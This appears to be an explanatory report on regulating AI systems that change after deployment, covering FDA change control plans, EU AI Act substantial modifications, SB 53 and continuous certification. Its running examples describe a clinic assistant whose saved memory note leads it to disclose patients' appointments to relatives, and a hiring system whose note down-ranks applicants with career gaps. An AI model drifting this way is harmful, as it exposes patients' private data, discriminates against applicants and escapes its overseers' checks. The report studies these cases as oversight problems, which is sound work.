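A change can test well and still fall outside a plan. In another of the FDA's examples, a program checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its maker trains it to find collapsed lungs on the same images. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but it needs a new submission because the plan did not mention it. The maker of a skin-lesion program may add two smartphones whose cameras meet the specifications in its plan, but it may not add a heat-sensing camera or offer the program directly to patients.

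*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update of this kind to Fibresolve, a program for diagnosing a form of lung scarring called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Its maker retrained the locked device under a plan that the FDA had authorized with the original. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears), and the maker had to show that it was no worse than the old version for subgroups of patients. The maker kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. Because Fibresolve doesn't change between updates, its latest test results always describe the version that doctors are using.

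### Automatic changes and local changes

Unlike the Fibresolve update, Elm's note was saved automatically by the assistant and affected only one clinic. The FDA asks makers to specify, for every planned change, whether it will be made automatically and where it will apply.

A change is automatic if software makes it without human involvement, and manual if a person has to act, review or decide at some step. A global change is the same on every device on the market, while a local change, also called a local adaptation, depends on the site or the patient. The two distinctions are independent, so automatic and manual changes can each be global or local.

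| | Global: the same for all customers | Local: different by site or patient |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual** | A maker retrains the patient monitor and sends the new version to every hospital | A maker retrains ventilator software for particular hospitals |
| **Automatic** | The vendor's software pools lessons from all clinics and updates every copy overnight | Elm's copy saves a note about relatives |

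The FDA wrote in 2024 that it "will consider" plans for automatic changes, but that they add a degree of complexity and that its decisions will depend partly on its own experience with such plans. It suggests that makers limit how far automatic updates can go, and recommends that they discuss their ideas with the agency before applying. For a local change, the maker should explain which local conditions justify it. Makers should also state how often they expect to update a device, which can range from once a year or less to continuously.

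In the FDA's example of a local change, software recommends ventilator settings, including the volume of air per breath and per minute, and a health worker enters them into the ventilator. When the maker applied for authorization, it had too little data on patients with a particular condition. Its plan allows it to retrain the model later for those patients and to optimize performance at different sites. The protocol requires the maker to check the new recommendations against patient outcomes and harmful events. If the new version meets the criteria, the maker installs it only at the sites concerned and explains in the labels how the model takes account of local experience.

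In the same example, the maker also departs from its plan when it retrains the model for the same patients but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. The FDA would require a new submission even though the plan lists this change, because the agency approved the change together with a specific test method.

In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, the ventilator plan covers the state at release, z₀, and authorizes moves to certain other states. The maker must run a test before each move. Sites can then have different versions if each version has passed its test. The clinics' assistant has an update mechanism, U, but no test between writing a note and acting on it. A plan for the assistant would have to add one.

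The FDA's examples also assume that the maker carries out the change. Quay's manager made a manual, local change when she let the assistant submit claims without review, but she works for the customer. The vendor could commit in a plan to limits on what customers may permit, but it could not promise what any particular customer would choose.

### Labels, versions and records

Users of a device with an authorized plan need to know that the device may change. The FDA recommends that the label state that the device uses machine learning and has a PCCP. After each update, the maker should describe the change, the data and tests behind it, the device's current performance and how users will learn of further changes. Labels should cover both site-specific changes and changes made everywhere. They should not describe planned changes that the maker has not yet made, because a hospital might think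 it already has them.

The maker also has to identify versions. The FDA's authorization letter cites the plan by title and version number. If a device carries a unique device identifier, a label code that distinguishes models and versions, each new version needs a new code. Under the quality rule that applied in 2024, makers had to keep records for the device's expected life, and for at least two years after its commercial release. A new quality rule, based on the international standard ISO 13485, replaced most of the old one on February 2, 2026. The FDA had described the two sets of requirements as substantially similar.

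With these records, an investigator could find out which version of a monitor a hospital was using on a given day, what had changed since the original, and which tests that version had passed. The regulator at Elm, by contrast, has only a version name that both clinics share. But labels and codes work best when there are few versions. If an assistant saved several notes a day at each of a thousand clinics, treating every note as a new version would produce far more labels than anyone could read.

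Before each change, the maker checks whether the plan lists the change and whether it has followed the protocol exactly. If so, the maker documents the change and goes ahead. If not, the ordinary rules apply, which usually means a new submission. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission. The maker may skip a planned change or file a separate submission for it.

Departing from an authorized plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under the statute, which prohibits selling such products across state lines. The FDA can seize the devices, seek an injunction, or take other legal action.

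The law also limits how changes made under a plan can affect later devices. A competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version from before the planned changes. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission. In such a submission, the original maker summarizes the changes made so far so that the FDA understands the current device, but the agency doesn't intend to review again whether each change was adequate.

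### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used the option. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices they found, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The FDA authorized the first of these plans in the third quarter of 2023.

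*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* extends the count to April 2026 for radiology, the field with the most AI devices. It identifies 870 different radiology AI devices, of which 34 (about 4%) have a plan, although many of the 870 would have reached the market before plans were available. Use is growing, since the FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025 alone. The review also reports 170 devices with plans across all medical fields, many more than the 43 found by Dabek and colleagues, probably because its count includes devices without AI and some from early 2026.

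Most planned changes to radiology devices involve retraining on new data, supporting more equipment or improving the algorithm. A manufacturer's engineers can prepare and test all of these before release, as Fibresolve's manufacturer did.

It is unclear whether the FDA has authorized any device that learns continuously in use, or any that is based on generative AI, as the clinics' assistant is. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing adaptive medical AI, counts more than 1,500 authorized devices by June 2026 and describes those on the market as "generally locked", which leaves room for exceptions. An authorized plan does not prove that a device learns continuously. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the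 model. The limit on replacing the model would matter to an agent's vendor, which may want to switch models whenever a better one appears.

The record so far therefore supports approving occasional updates to locked software in advance. It offers little evidence about automatic local changes, the kind that made Elm's copy differ from Quay's.

The FDA nevertheless intends to rely more widely on predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). It recently denied a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas on scans, from 510(k) review. According to the radiology review, the decision confirms that PCCPs are the agency's preferred way to manage changes after sale. The FDA's draft *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* proposes a similar policy for devices beyond AI, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists completing the draft among the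 agency's priorities for 2026.

### Criticisms of the public record and of monitoring

Hospitals usually can't read a device's full plan, so they have to rely on a public summary, and these summaries vary in quality. Of the 43 plans that Dabek and colleagues examined, 90% had a public list of modifications, 83% a protocol, 74% an account of how the maker would notify users, and 72% an impact assessment. Eglovitch reports that, among plans with a notification method, 70% used changes to the label or instructions and 18% used release notes.

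The radiology review is more critical because it scored how complete the documentation was. The 34 devices scored from 0 to 8, with an average of 5, on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance. For nine of them, the FDA's database conflicted with the device's own summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the conflict by hand. The public summaries described no continuous monitoring of performance and no preset level of drift that would trigger retraining. A hospital could learn from them that its scanner software might change, but not what would prompt a change or how anyone would notice a decline in performance.

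The FDA reviews the entire plan, while the public summary can omit trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A trigger missing from the summary may still be in the plan, so a vague summary does not show that the FDA approved a vague plan. But details left out of the summary do not help the hospital decide whether to trust an update. The radiology review recommends that the FDA make standardized public reporting of these controls a condition of authorizing a plan. That seems reasonable, since a drift threshold would reveal little about how a model works.

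Monitoring is harder. The FDA's main source of information about devices in use is its database of adverse events, such as injuries and malfunctions. *AEGIS* argues that the database cannot capture gradual decline, because such decline is not a reportable event. If the patient monitor's sensitivity fell from 90% to 85%, the monitor would miss five more of every hundred emergencies, but staff who dealt with each miss separately might never see the pattern.

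Defenders of the system can point to the protocol, in which the FDA asks how and how often the maker will track performance, and when it will return to an earlier version. Baumhardt thinks the change from "real-world monitoring" to post-market surveillance suggests a more formal approach. ISO 13485, now part of the US quality rule, requires makers to gather information from several sources and analyze it for trends. The FDA has also put new frameworks for evaluating real-world performance on its 2026 agenda, but Hogan Lovells describes them as "yet to come". Until they arrive, much depends on what each maker proposes in its plan and whether the FDA insists on more.

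Low uptake is a weakness of the policy, since plans can improve devices only if makers file them. Dabek and colleagues call it a possible "missed opportunity" and conclude that unidentified barriers remain, because makers with differing levels of experience have obtained authorization. Some makers may have no significant changes in mind, while others may expect to change the device but not yet know how. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* identifies this second problem as a basic limit of plans, which cover only changes that a maker can anticipate when it applies. Makers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes that early.

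The ventilator's maker could foresee that it would eventually have data on more patients, and it knew what a better recommendation would look like. The assistant's vendor could have foreseen in March that clinics would correct the assistant. But to list the change at Elm and write a test for it, the vendor would have had to predict what Elm's receptionists would teach the assistant about patients' relatives.

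## How AI laws decide when a changed system needs new documents

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, also lets a company describe in advance how its system will keep learning after sale. Changes that fit the description don't require a new assessment. But the Act covers much more than medical devices, and in most cases the company that writes the description also approves it.

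These rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Booking appointments and filing insurance claims are not on the list, so the clinics' assistant would probably fall outside the rules. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gives an example from hiring, in which a retailer buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs.

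Suppose this system has a memory like the one in the clinics' assistant. Store managers repeatedly move applicants with employment gaps down the list, and after some weeks the system saves a note that the retailer prefers unbroken work histories. It then starts to rank parents who took several years off below other applicants, although its weights have not changed since the retailer bought it.

### What counts as a substantial modification

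Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider, usually the company that developed it, carries out a conformity assessment. The assessment must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. If somebody later makes a substantial modification, the Act treats the result as a new system that needs a new assessment.

Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. As a formula:

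substantial modification = change to the system AND unplanned AND (compliance affected OR purpose altered)

Nobody planned the retailer's note, and if it lowers the scores of women, who take career breaks more often than men, it probably affects compliance. The need for new documents then depends on whether a saved note counts as a change to the system.

The Act's preamble sets a slightly lower threshold than the article. Recital 128, as given on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page, calls for a new assessment after a change that "may affect" compliance, while the article requires that the change does affect it. If nobody has measured a note's effects, a provider would have to act on a reasonable suspicion under the preamble's wording but could wait for a test result under the article's. The preamble helps courts interpret the articles but cannot override them.

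Schnurr thinks the retailer would probably be making a substantial modification if it used the system to assess existing employees for promotion, fed it their performance reviews and added a feature that analyzes video recordings. Smaller changes are harder to classify, such as when the retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, or when the vendor replaces the underlying model. Lowering the cut-off can alter the system's risks without changing its code or training data. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a group of companies similarly complains that the definition "remains vaguely described".

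On new assessments, Schnurr cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a provider need not repeat tests or rewrite documents on aspects that the modification does not affect.

### Changes planned at the first assessment

Article 43(4) contains the exception for planned changes to high-risk systems that keep learning once they are on sale or in use. A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the system must stay within the limits set in its risk assessment. AESIA's *Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, reproduces the text of Article 43(4).

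The technical documentation is the Act's version of an audit file, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its contents. Point 2(f) requires a detailed description of any planned changes and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. Point 2(g) requires the test procedures, logs, and signed, dated test reports, including reports on those changes.

A provider therefore can't just write that its system will learn from its users. The provider of the retailer's system could state that it may save notes about store locations, shifts and required certificates but never about applicants' careers, and describe a filter that blocks any note outside those three topics. It could then fill several sample memories with permitted notes, test the system with each and file the results. The note about career gaps would fall outside this plan, and finding it in the system's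 memory would show that the filter had failed.

Annex IV also requires a version number and a description of relevant changes "made by the provider" during the system's life. That entry would cover a new model from the vendor, but would not obviously cover the note, because it came from the retailer's managers and the system itself.

### Feedback loops and monitoring after sale

Some duties apply even without a substantial modification. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life. If a system keeps learning, the provider must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

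The retailer's system could easily develop such a feedback loop. Because of the note, few applicants with career gaps reach the shortlist. Managers hire from the shortlist, so nearly everyone they hire has an unbroken work history. If the system also learns from hiring decisions, it will treat these hires as further support for the note and may apply it more strictly. The provider could reduce this risk by preventing the system from learning from choices that its own rankings shaped.

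Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life and check that it still complies. The plan for this post-market monitoring is part of the technical documentation. Monitoring could reveal the note if the provider regularly compared how often men and women reach the shortlist at each customer, since an average across all customers might hide a change at one retailer.

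The Act leaves the format of the plan to providers. The Commission originally had the power to impose a template, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, removed that power. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

### When the rules apply

The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The general start date had been August 2, 2026. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products. No company has yet had to rely on Article 43(4), so there is no record of its use to compare with the FDA's experience.

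The Omnibus uses a different test for systems already on the market when the rules start to apply. The Act will cover them only if they undergo "significant changes in their designs" after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030, regardless. Further units of the same type and model are also exempt while the design stays the same.

This could leave a large gap for systems with memory. Saving a note does not change a system's design in any ordinary sense. If the retailer's vendor launches its product in November 2027, each customer's copy could keep saving notes for years without the vendor having to assess it. A company that launches the same product a month later would have to assess it first.

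### How the exception compares with an FDA plan

| | Predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in the US | Planned changes under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who approves the plan** | The FDA | Usually the provider; an outside assessor for some systems |
| **How specific it must be** | A few specific changes, each with a test method and acceptance criteria | A "detailed description" with test reports; no set number or format |
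| **Local adaptation** | Possible, if the plan justifies it | Not mentioned |
| **After an unplanned change** | Usually a new submission if the change is significant | A new conformity assessment if the change affects compliance or purpose |

The largest difference is who approves the plan. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that providers in seven of the eight areas covered by Annex III, including employment, must assess their own systems. Each provider checks its quality management system, technical documentation and development process, and no outsider reviews the result before sale. In the eighth area, biometrics, the provider needs an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless it fully applies official standards or specifications. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedures in their own laws.

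According to SpringLex's *Annex 7*, an online copy of that part of the Act, a notified body also examines changes that the provider reports after approval and decides whether a reassessment is necessary. The retailer's vendor would make that decision itself.

Schnurr points out that providers can strategically choose how broadly to define the first assessment, because a broader one covers more later changes. A provider that approves its own plan therefore has a reason to make it broad. The need to test the planned changes somewhat limits how broad the plan can be, and authorities can examine the file later. But the FDA can reject a vague plan before it affects any patients, while an EU authority might not see the retailer's plan until someone complained.

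The Act is more open than the FDA to automatic changes. Its preamble describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", whereas the FDA has said only that it will consider plans for automatic changes. The preamble's wording doesn't limit the exception to changes made to every copy of a system, so it could cover separate adaptation for each customer. However, Article 43(4) doesn't specify how a provider should test thousands of copies that each learn something different.

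An unplanned change can also shift responsibility. If the retailer made a substantial modification, it would become the provider of the modified system. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor would then have to give the retailer technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing.

### Whether a growing memory is a change to the system

A vendor could argue that the note about career gaps is not a change to its system. The system it assessed already had a memory and a mechanism for writing to it, and the code, weights and mechanism are the same after a thousand notes. A payroll program does not become a new product whenever a company adds an employee to its database. In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, the provider assessed the update mechanism U, and the state z is data that U produces. Annex IV's reference to changes "made by the provider" fits this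 view. Treating each note as a change also seems unworkable, because the vendor might have to consider thousands of new notes every day.

The Act's text better supports the opposite view. The high-risk rules apply to systems, of which the model is only one part, and the definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment". In its February 2025 guidelines on that definition, the Commission said an adapted system may produce different results from the same inputs, as Elm's copy did. The preamble also describes learning without mentioning weights.

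Schnurr thinks changes outside the weights could also affect compliance, including revised system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), additional data sources and reconfigured filters. The retailer's note works much like a line in a system prompt. If the vendor had added the same line for every customer, it could hardly deny that it had changed the system.

The broader reading would not require a new assessment for every note, because a substantial modification must also affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. A note about a store's opening hours does neither. The few notes that matter would be hard to find. The provider would have to test how notes affect the system or restrict what it may save, and either would take more work than tracking version numbers.

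Another of Schnurr's examples shows how a system can behave differently when nothing inside it has changed. A hospital uses one program to estimate patients' risks before surgery and another to monitor them on the ward afterwards. The ward program uses the first program's estimates to set its alarm thresholds. When the first program's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, the estimates change, and the ward program may become less accurate. Neither program has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. The ward program's estimates come from another program, whereas a system with a memory writes and keeps that memory itself, which is a good reason to count the memory as part of the system.

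No official guidance appears to settle when a changed system needs new documents. In June 2026, Schnurr was still waiting for the Commission's guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission had published draft guidelines on May 19, but Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* describes them as help in deciding which systems are high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that they cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. This could bring more agents under the Act without explaining when a change to one counts as substantial.

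Harmonized standards, which give providers a legal presumption of compliance, don't yet fill the gap. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one, on quality management, has appeared and that the others are still in development.

The Omnibus added a list of codes that specify which technologies a notified body is competent to assess. One code covers systems that learn from their environment, except those under a separate code for emerging technologies, which includes agentic AI. The codes show that lawmakers considered both kinds of system, but the codes don't define what counts as a change.

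Until there is guidance, a cautious provider can describe the memory in its technical documentation, limit what the memory may contain and test it as a planned change. Article 43(4) then protects the provider if a court later decides that saved notes are changes to the system, as long as the notes stay within those limits. Even if the court decides otherwise, the provider has already done much of the work that Articles 15 and 72 require.

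### General-purpose models and California's SB 53

Since August 2025, the Act has applied separate rules to developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Many developers follow these rules through a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that sign the code's transparency chapter promise to update a model's documentation when the information in it changes, and to keep earlier versions for ten years after the model reaches the market.

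For the most powerful models, the Code also requires a safety report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that its case for releasing the model no longer holds. Further training, new tools, serious incidents and material changes in how people use the model can all give it such a reason. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

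The Code therefore tracks a model in use more closely than a version number does. If a developer learned that saved memories often weakened its model's refusals, it would have reason to revise its report. But the report would describe the problem for the model as a whole, so the retailer could not use it to find out what its own copy had saved.

According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another company's modification must use about a third of the computing power that went into the original before the Commission considers the result a new general-purpose model. Saving notes involves no training, so a copy could accumulate them forever without approaching that threshold. Orrick also finds that the Commission's guidelines don't establish who must ensure that smaller modifications comply with the Act.

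California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use, and large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers can include all this in a system card.

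SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". Extensive retraining that gave a model dangerous new abilities would likely count, but a new memory feature probably would not, because the phrase applies to the model itself. This may be why OpenAI could launch its dots agents on GPT-6 Astra, which already had a card, without publishing a separate one. Notes that an agent saves for a customer are even less likely to count, since the developer deploys nothing new when the agent saves one.

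### Can rules for static models govern models that learn?

In a Lawfare article, *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, the law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) doubts that rules based on a finished model would still work if models learned continually. SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models use computing power as a rough measure of what a model can do. That measure would become less reliable if models gained abilities through use. There could also be at least as many different models as users, which Wilf-Townsend thinks could end regulation that targets models.

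Audits before release would have the same weakness. A model might fail a test of dangerous biology skills at that stage, then gradually acquire them while working in a pharmaceutical company's laboratory. Users might also wear down a safeguard without meaning to.

Some scholars would rather supervise how AI companies manage risk than regulate individual models. Wilf-Townsend expects continual learning to weaken this approach as well, because important changes would happen after the company had finished its work. In one example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software firm adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's daily use unintentionally makes it discriminate again. Of the three, the insurance agent probably knows the least about how to prevent this.

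Wilf-Townsend writes about models that change their weights, and calls the predictions speculative because no leading general-purpose model had yet learned that way. Wilf-Townsend treats memory features as a more modest development. The warning about computing thresholds is less urgent for agents with memory, because notes are less likely than retraining to give a model dangerous new scientific abilities. The insurance example, however, doesn't depend on a change in the weights, since the retailer's managers produced much the same result with a saved note.

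The argument also applies less to the EU's high-risk rules than to SB 53, because the EU rules depend on what a system is for and Article 43(4) already provides for learning after sale. That article resembles an option Wilf-Townsend suggests, in which regulators control how developers allow their models to change. Vendors that host the memories of their customers' agents are well placed to comply, because they can still filter notes and lock rules. They would lose much of that control if customers ran the agents on their own computers.

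Wilf-Townsend also expects pressure for continuous monitoring, possibly of each user's copy, and warns that this could threaten privacy. At the retailer, a monitor would need to read the notes to find the one about career gaps, and some notes might describe individual applicants.

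## The case for continuous certification

Supporters of continuous certification welcome the kind of monitoring that Wilf-Townsend expects, and they think a changing system's certificate should lapse unless current evidence from that monitoring supports renewing it. ETSI (2026), one of three standards organizations that the EU officially recognizes, argues that audits at a single point in time are "no longer sufficient" for systems that change through updates, retraining and new data.

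Traditional audits typically take place every six to twelve months, according to *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a page from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. If an auditor had certified the clinics' assistant in March for one year, the certificate would still have been valid when Elm's copy disclosed the appointment in September. A weekly check on who receives appointment details might have caught the effect of the copy's note within days.

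Such a check also doesn't require anyone to predict changes, a requirement that limits plans approved in advance. To measure how often the assistant gives appointment details to the wrong person, the vendor only has to know which result would be bad.

### Dynamic certification

Dynamic certification applies this idea to robots and drones. A regulator certifies a system for particular uses in particular settings, then revises those permissions as evidence comes in. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that is at first certified to fly only over rural areas in daylight. If it performs well, the regulator can extend its certificate to more populated areas or to night flights. If its performance declines or a new risk appears, the regulator can restrict or revoke the certificate.

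The evidence comes from three stages of testing. In early-phase testing, designers use mathematical models and simulations, often before they have built anything, because the design is easiest to change then. In transitional testing, they put the system into controlled real settings, such as a secluded part of a city for a delivery robot, and create situations where it is likely to fail. In confirmatory testing, the system does its real job under close supervision. Testers look for unreliable performance and for cases where the system does what its designers intended but not what its users want.

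Designers can return to an earlier stage. In the original worked example, a delivery drone must land on the spot whenever it loses its wireless connection, which is dangerous if a ground robot is in the way. The designers don't yet know the probability of losing the connection, p₁, or of regaining it, p₂. They first assume the two are equal and calculate that the drone will deliver its package safely at least about 93% of the time. If later flights show that p₁ and p₂ differ, the designers return to the model and recalculate with separate values. They might then allow the drone to fly only where p₁ is at most 15%.

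Drug approval is the precedent for this approach, and it shows that a regulator can grant permission in stages. The FDA first approves a new drug for narrow uses, then adds others as further studies establish that it is safe. But a drug that passes a trial in adults is chemically the same when its maker later tests it in children, while an agent with a memory may have changed between stages. Testers would therefore have to repeat some of the earlier tests before relying on their results.

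Bakirtzis and colleagues emphasize legal and social requirements. They argue that the meaning of a term like fairness depends on the use, so the people affected should help define it. At Elm, that would mean asking patients whether their children may learn their appointment times, whereas the assistant learned its rule from the receptionists.

Under dynamic certification, Quay's manager would have needed evidence from supervised claims before she let the assistant submit any without review, and the permission would have covered only that insurer's forms. If the error rate later rose, she would have had to resume reviewing the claims.

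### Turning a requirement into a metric

Dynamic certification provides a way to extend and withdraw permissions, but someone still has to decide what to measure. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) sets out a procedure for this. ETSI acknowledges that the EU's AI Act does not explicitly require continuous assessment, but expects future harmonized standards probably will.

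The provider first collects the requirements that apply to its system, including laws, standards, industry guidelines and its own policies. If two requirements conflict, the law takes priority, followed by harmonized standards. The provider then identifies the risks behind each requirement and chooses a metric, a threshold and a method of measurement. It records all this in a machine-readable file, so people can use the same document to understand the assessment and to configure the programs that carry it out.

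One of ETSI's examples is an assistant that summarizes customers' support tickets and drafts replies for staff, so it resembles the clinics' assistant. Customers' personal data could end up in its summaries or logs. The provider turns this risk into a test as follows.

| Item | Entry for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| **Sources** | EU data protection law and Article 15 of the AI Act |
| **Quality dimensions** | Privacy and accountability |
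| **Requirement** | No readable personal data in answers or logs |
| **Frequency** | Every week, and whenever the provider deploys a new version |
| **Metric** | The proportion of outputs and log entries in which a scan detects personal data |
| **Threshold** | At most 0.5% |
| **Measurement** | Software looks for names, email addresses and phone numbers in logs and a sample of outputs |
| **Retention of evidence** | 180 days |

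The requirement prohibits all leaks, but the threshold allows personal data in one of every 200 items. ETSI explains that scanning tools raise false alarms, so a limit of zero would often be impractical. The engineering team decides that a rate below 0.5% is an acceptable risk and documents the decision. More generally, ETSI requires providers to justify their thresholds by the system's intended use and operating setting.

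The retention period also matters. If the clinics' vendor kept its evidence for 180 days, a regulator who began investigating Elm in December would find no measurements from before June, even though the assistant saved its note that spring.

### The assessment cycle

An assessment cycle starts with a trigger. Some triggers are planned, such as a weekly schedule or the deployment of a new model. Others are unplanned, such as a drop in performance, a security anomaly or a marked change in the incoming data. When an agent saves a note to its memory, that is not a new deployment, so the vendor would have to define a separate trigger for new notes. For example, the vendor could run an assessment after every hundred notes, or whenever a note concerned patients' privacy.

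After a trigger, software collects the evidence, calculates the metric and compares it with the threshold. It then produces a report and updates the system's status. In ETSI's sample report for July 2025, the scan finds personal data in 0.3% of the items. If the software had checked 10,000 items, this would mean 30 detections, against a limit of 50. The report lists the requirement as passed, links to the evidence and gives the system's status as "conformant". The software repeats the measurement in the next cycle.

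ETSI also gives an example of a failure. A retailer uses a program to forecast demand for its products, and the provider checks every day whether recent data still resemble the data on which it trained the model. Its metric is the population stability index (PSI). To calculate the index, the provider divides the data into groups and compares each group's share of the total then and now:

PSI = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

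Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose half the orders in the training data came from phones and half from computers, and phones now account for three quarters. The phone orders contribute 0.25 × ln(1.5), or about 0.10, and the computer orders contribute −0.25 × ln(0.5), or about 0.17. The index is therefore about 0.27. If the shares had not changed, it would be zero.

ETSI's sample report also has a value of 0.27, above the provider's threshold of 0.20. The program's status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the provider has eight days to retrain the model on recent data and adjust the data processing. The following cycles will show whether the repair worked. The report includes no instruction for the retailer to stop using the forecasts in the meantime, so a failed assessment protects customers only if they hear about it and know what to do. ETSI recommends dashboards and alerts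 for the organizations that operate a system, which at Elm would mean the clinic's manager.

This index would not have detected the problem at Elm. It compares the inputs a system receives (x in the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues), and Elm's patients may have sent much the same messages in September as in March. The change was in the system's state, z. To detect it, the vendor would need to measure the assistant's replies or examine its memory.

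### Three routes to a conformity status

The same report can support three kinds of assessment. In a self-assessment, the provider reviews the report and records the system's status. In a third-party assessment, the provider gives the results and evidence to an outside body, which reaches its own conclusion. In certification, an accredited body audits a report from either of the other two assessments and decides whether to issue or revoke a certificate.

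ETSI envisages a "living certificate" that the certification body's software can renew or revoke automatically as new data arrive. The provider is liable for supplying the evidence continuously and for its integrity, while the certification body is liable for applying the rules correctly and impartially. Each scheme would still need a rule for what happens when the evidence stops. If a certificate stayed valid until a test failed, a provider could keep it by not testing. To prevent this, the scheme could make certificates expire after a short period unless a new passing result extends them.

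Knoblauch and Großmann (2026), in *Automating Lifecycle Compliance*, also extend their method to providers of the general-purpose models underneath such systems, aiming to produce a "continuously valid declaration of conformity". For the clinics' assistant, the company that made the model and the vendor that built the product could then each maintain a declaration for its own part.

### A trial on medical images

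Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025), in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, tried the method on a program that answers questions about medical images and was trained on ROCO, a collection of radiology images. They took their requirements from a questionnaire on AI in medical devices by IG-NB, an alliance of German notified bodies. An auditor would normally work through such a questionnaire with the manufacturer. The 2024 edition, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, which IG-NB published jointly with the notified bodies' European association, Team-NB, is 28 pages long.

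Knoblauch and Shrestha applied the questionnaire only partially, so their trial is evidence that an assessor can translate some industry guidelines into measurements for a real system, but it does not establish that automated checks could replace the full audit. The trial also covered only one system, whereas the clinics' vendor would have to assess many copies with different memories.

Independent trials would provide stronger evidence, because the people who tested the method also helped create it. Fraunhofer FOKUS, where Knoblauch works, played a key role in writing the ETSI specification, according to the institute's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*.

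In the conference presentation *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, Knoblauch (2023) acknowledged that some assessment remains manual, that choosing the metrics takes expertise and can be subjective, and that some aspects of quality cannot be measured. The example in the presentation was a program that classifies vehicles for traffic management. Its targets included no personal data in the training set and a 10% improvement in resistance to attacks. A computer can check whether a provider has met such targets, but people have to decide whether a 10% improvement is enough.

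### What assessors find difficult

In *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) use "impermanence" to mean the tendency of AI systems to change, whether by accident, through updates or because their developers designed them to learn. They interviewed 26 experts about how this affects assessment. Fourteen were technical specialists in industry, eight were researchers and only four were assessors, so the results mostly reflect the views of people who build or study AI systems.

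The interviews support the main argument for continuous certification. Brecker and colleagues conclude that an AI assessment should not have a fixed period of validity, such as the three years that EU data protection law allows for its certificates. For example, the grocery delivery company Instacart used a program to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic suddenly changed what people bought. Under a rule that required reassessment only after a software change, this drop would not have triggered one.

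But the interviews also showed that continuous assessment is difficult, because a learning system is supposed to change and assessors struggle to tell harmful changes from useful ones. At Elm, an increase in messages to relatives could have meant that the assistant was breaking a privacy rule, or that more patients had given their children permission to manage their appointments. Someone would have to check the patients' files to find out which, because a count of messages would not be enough.

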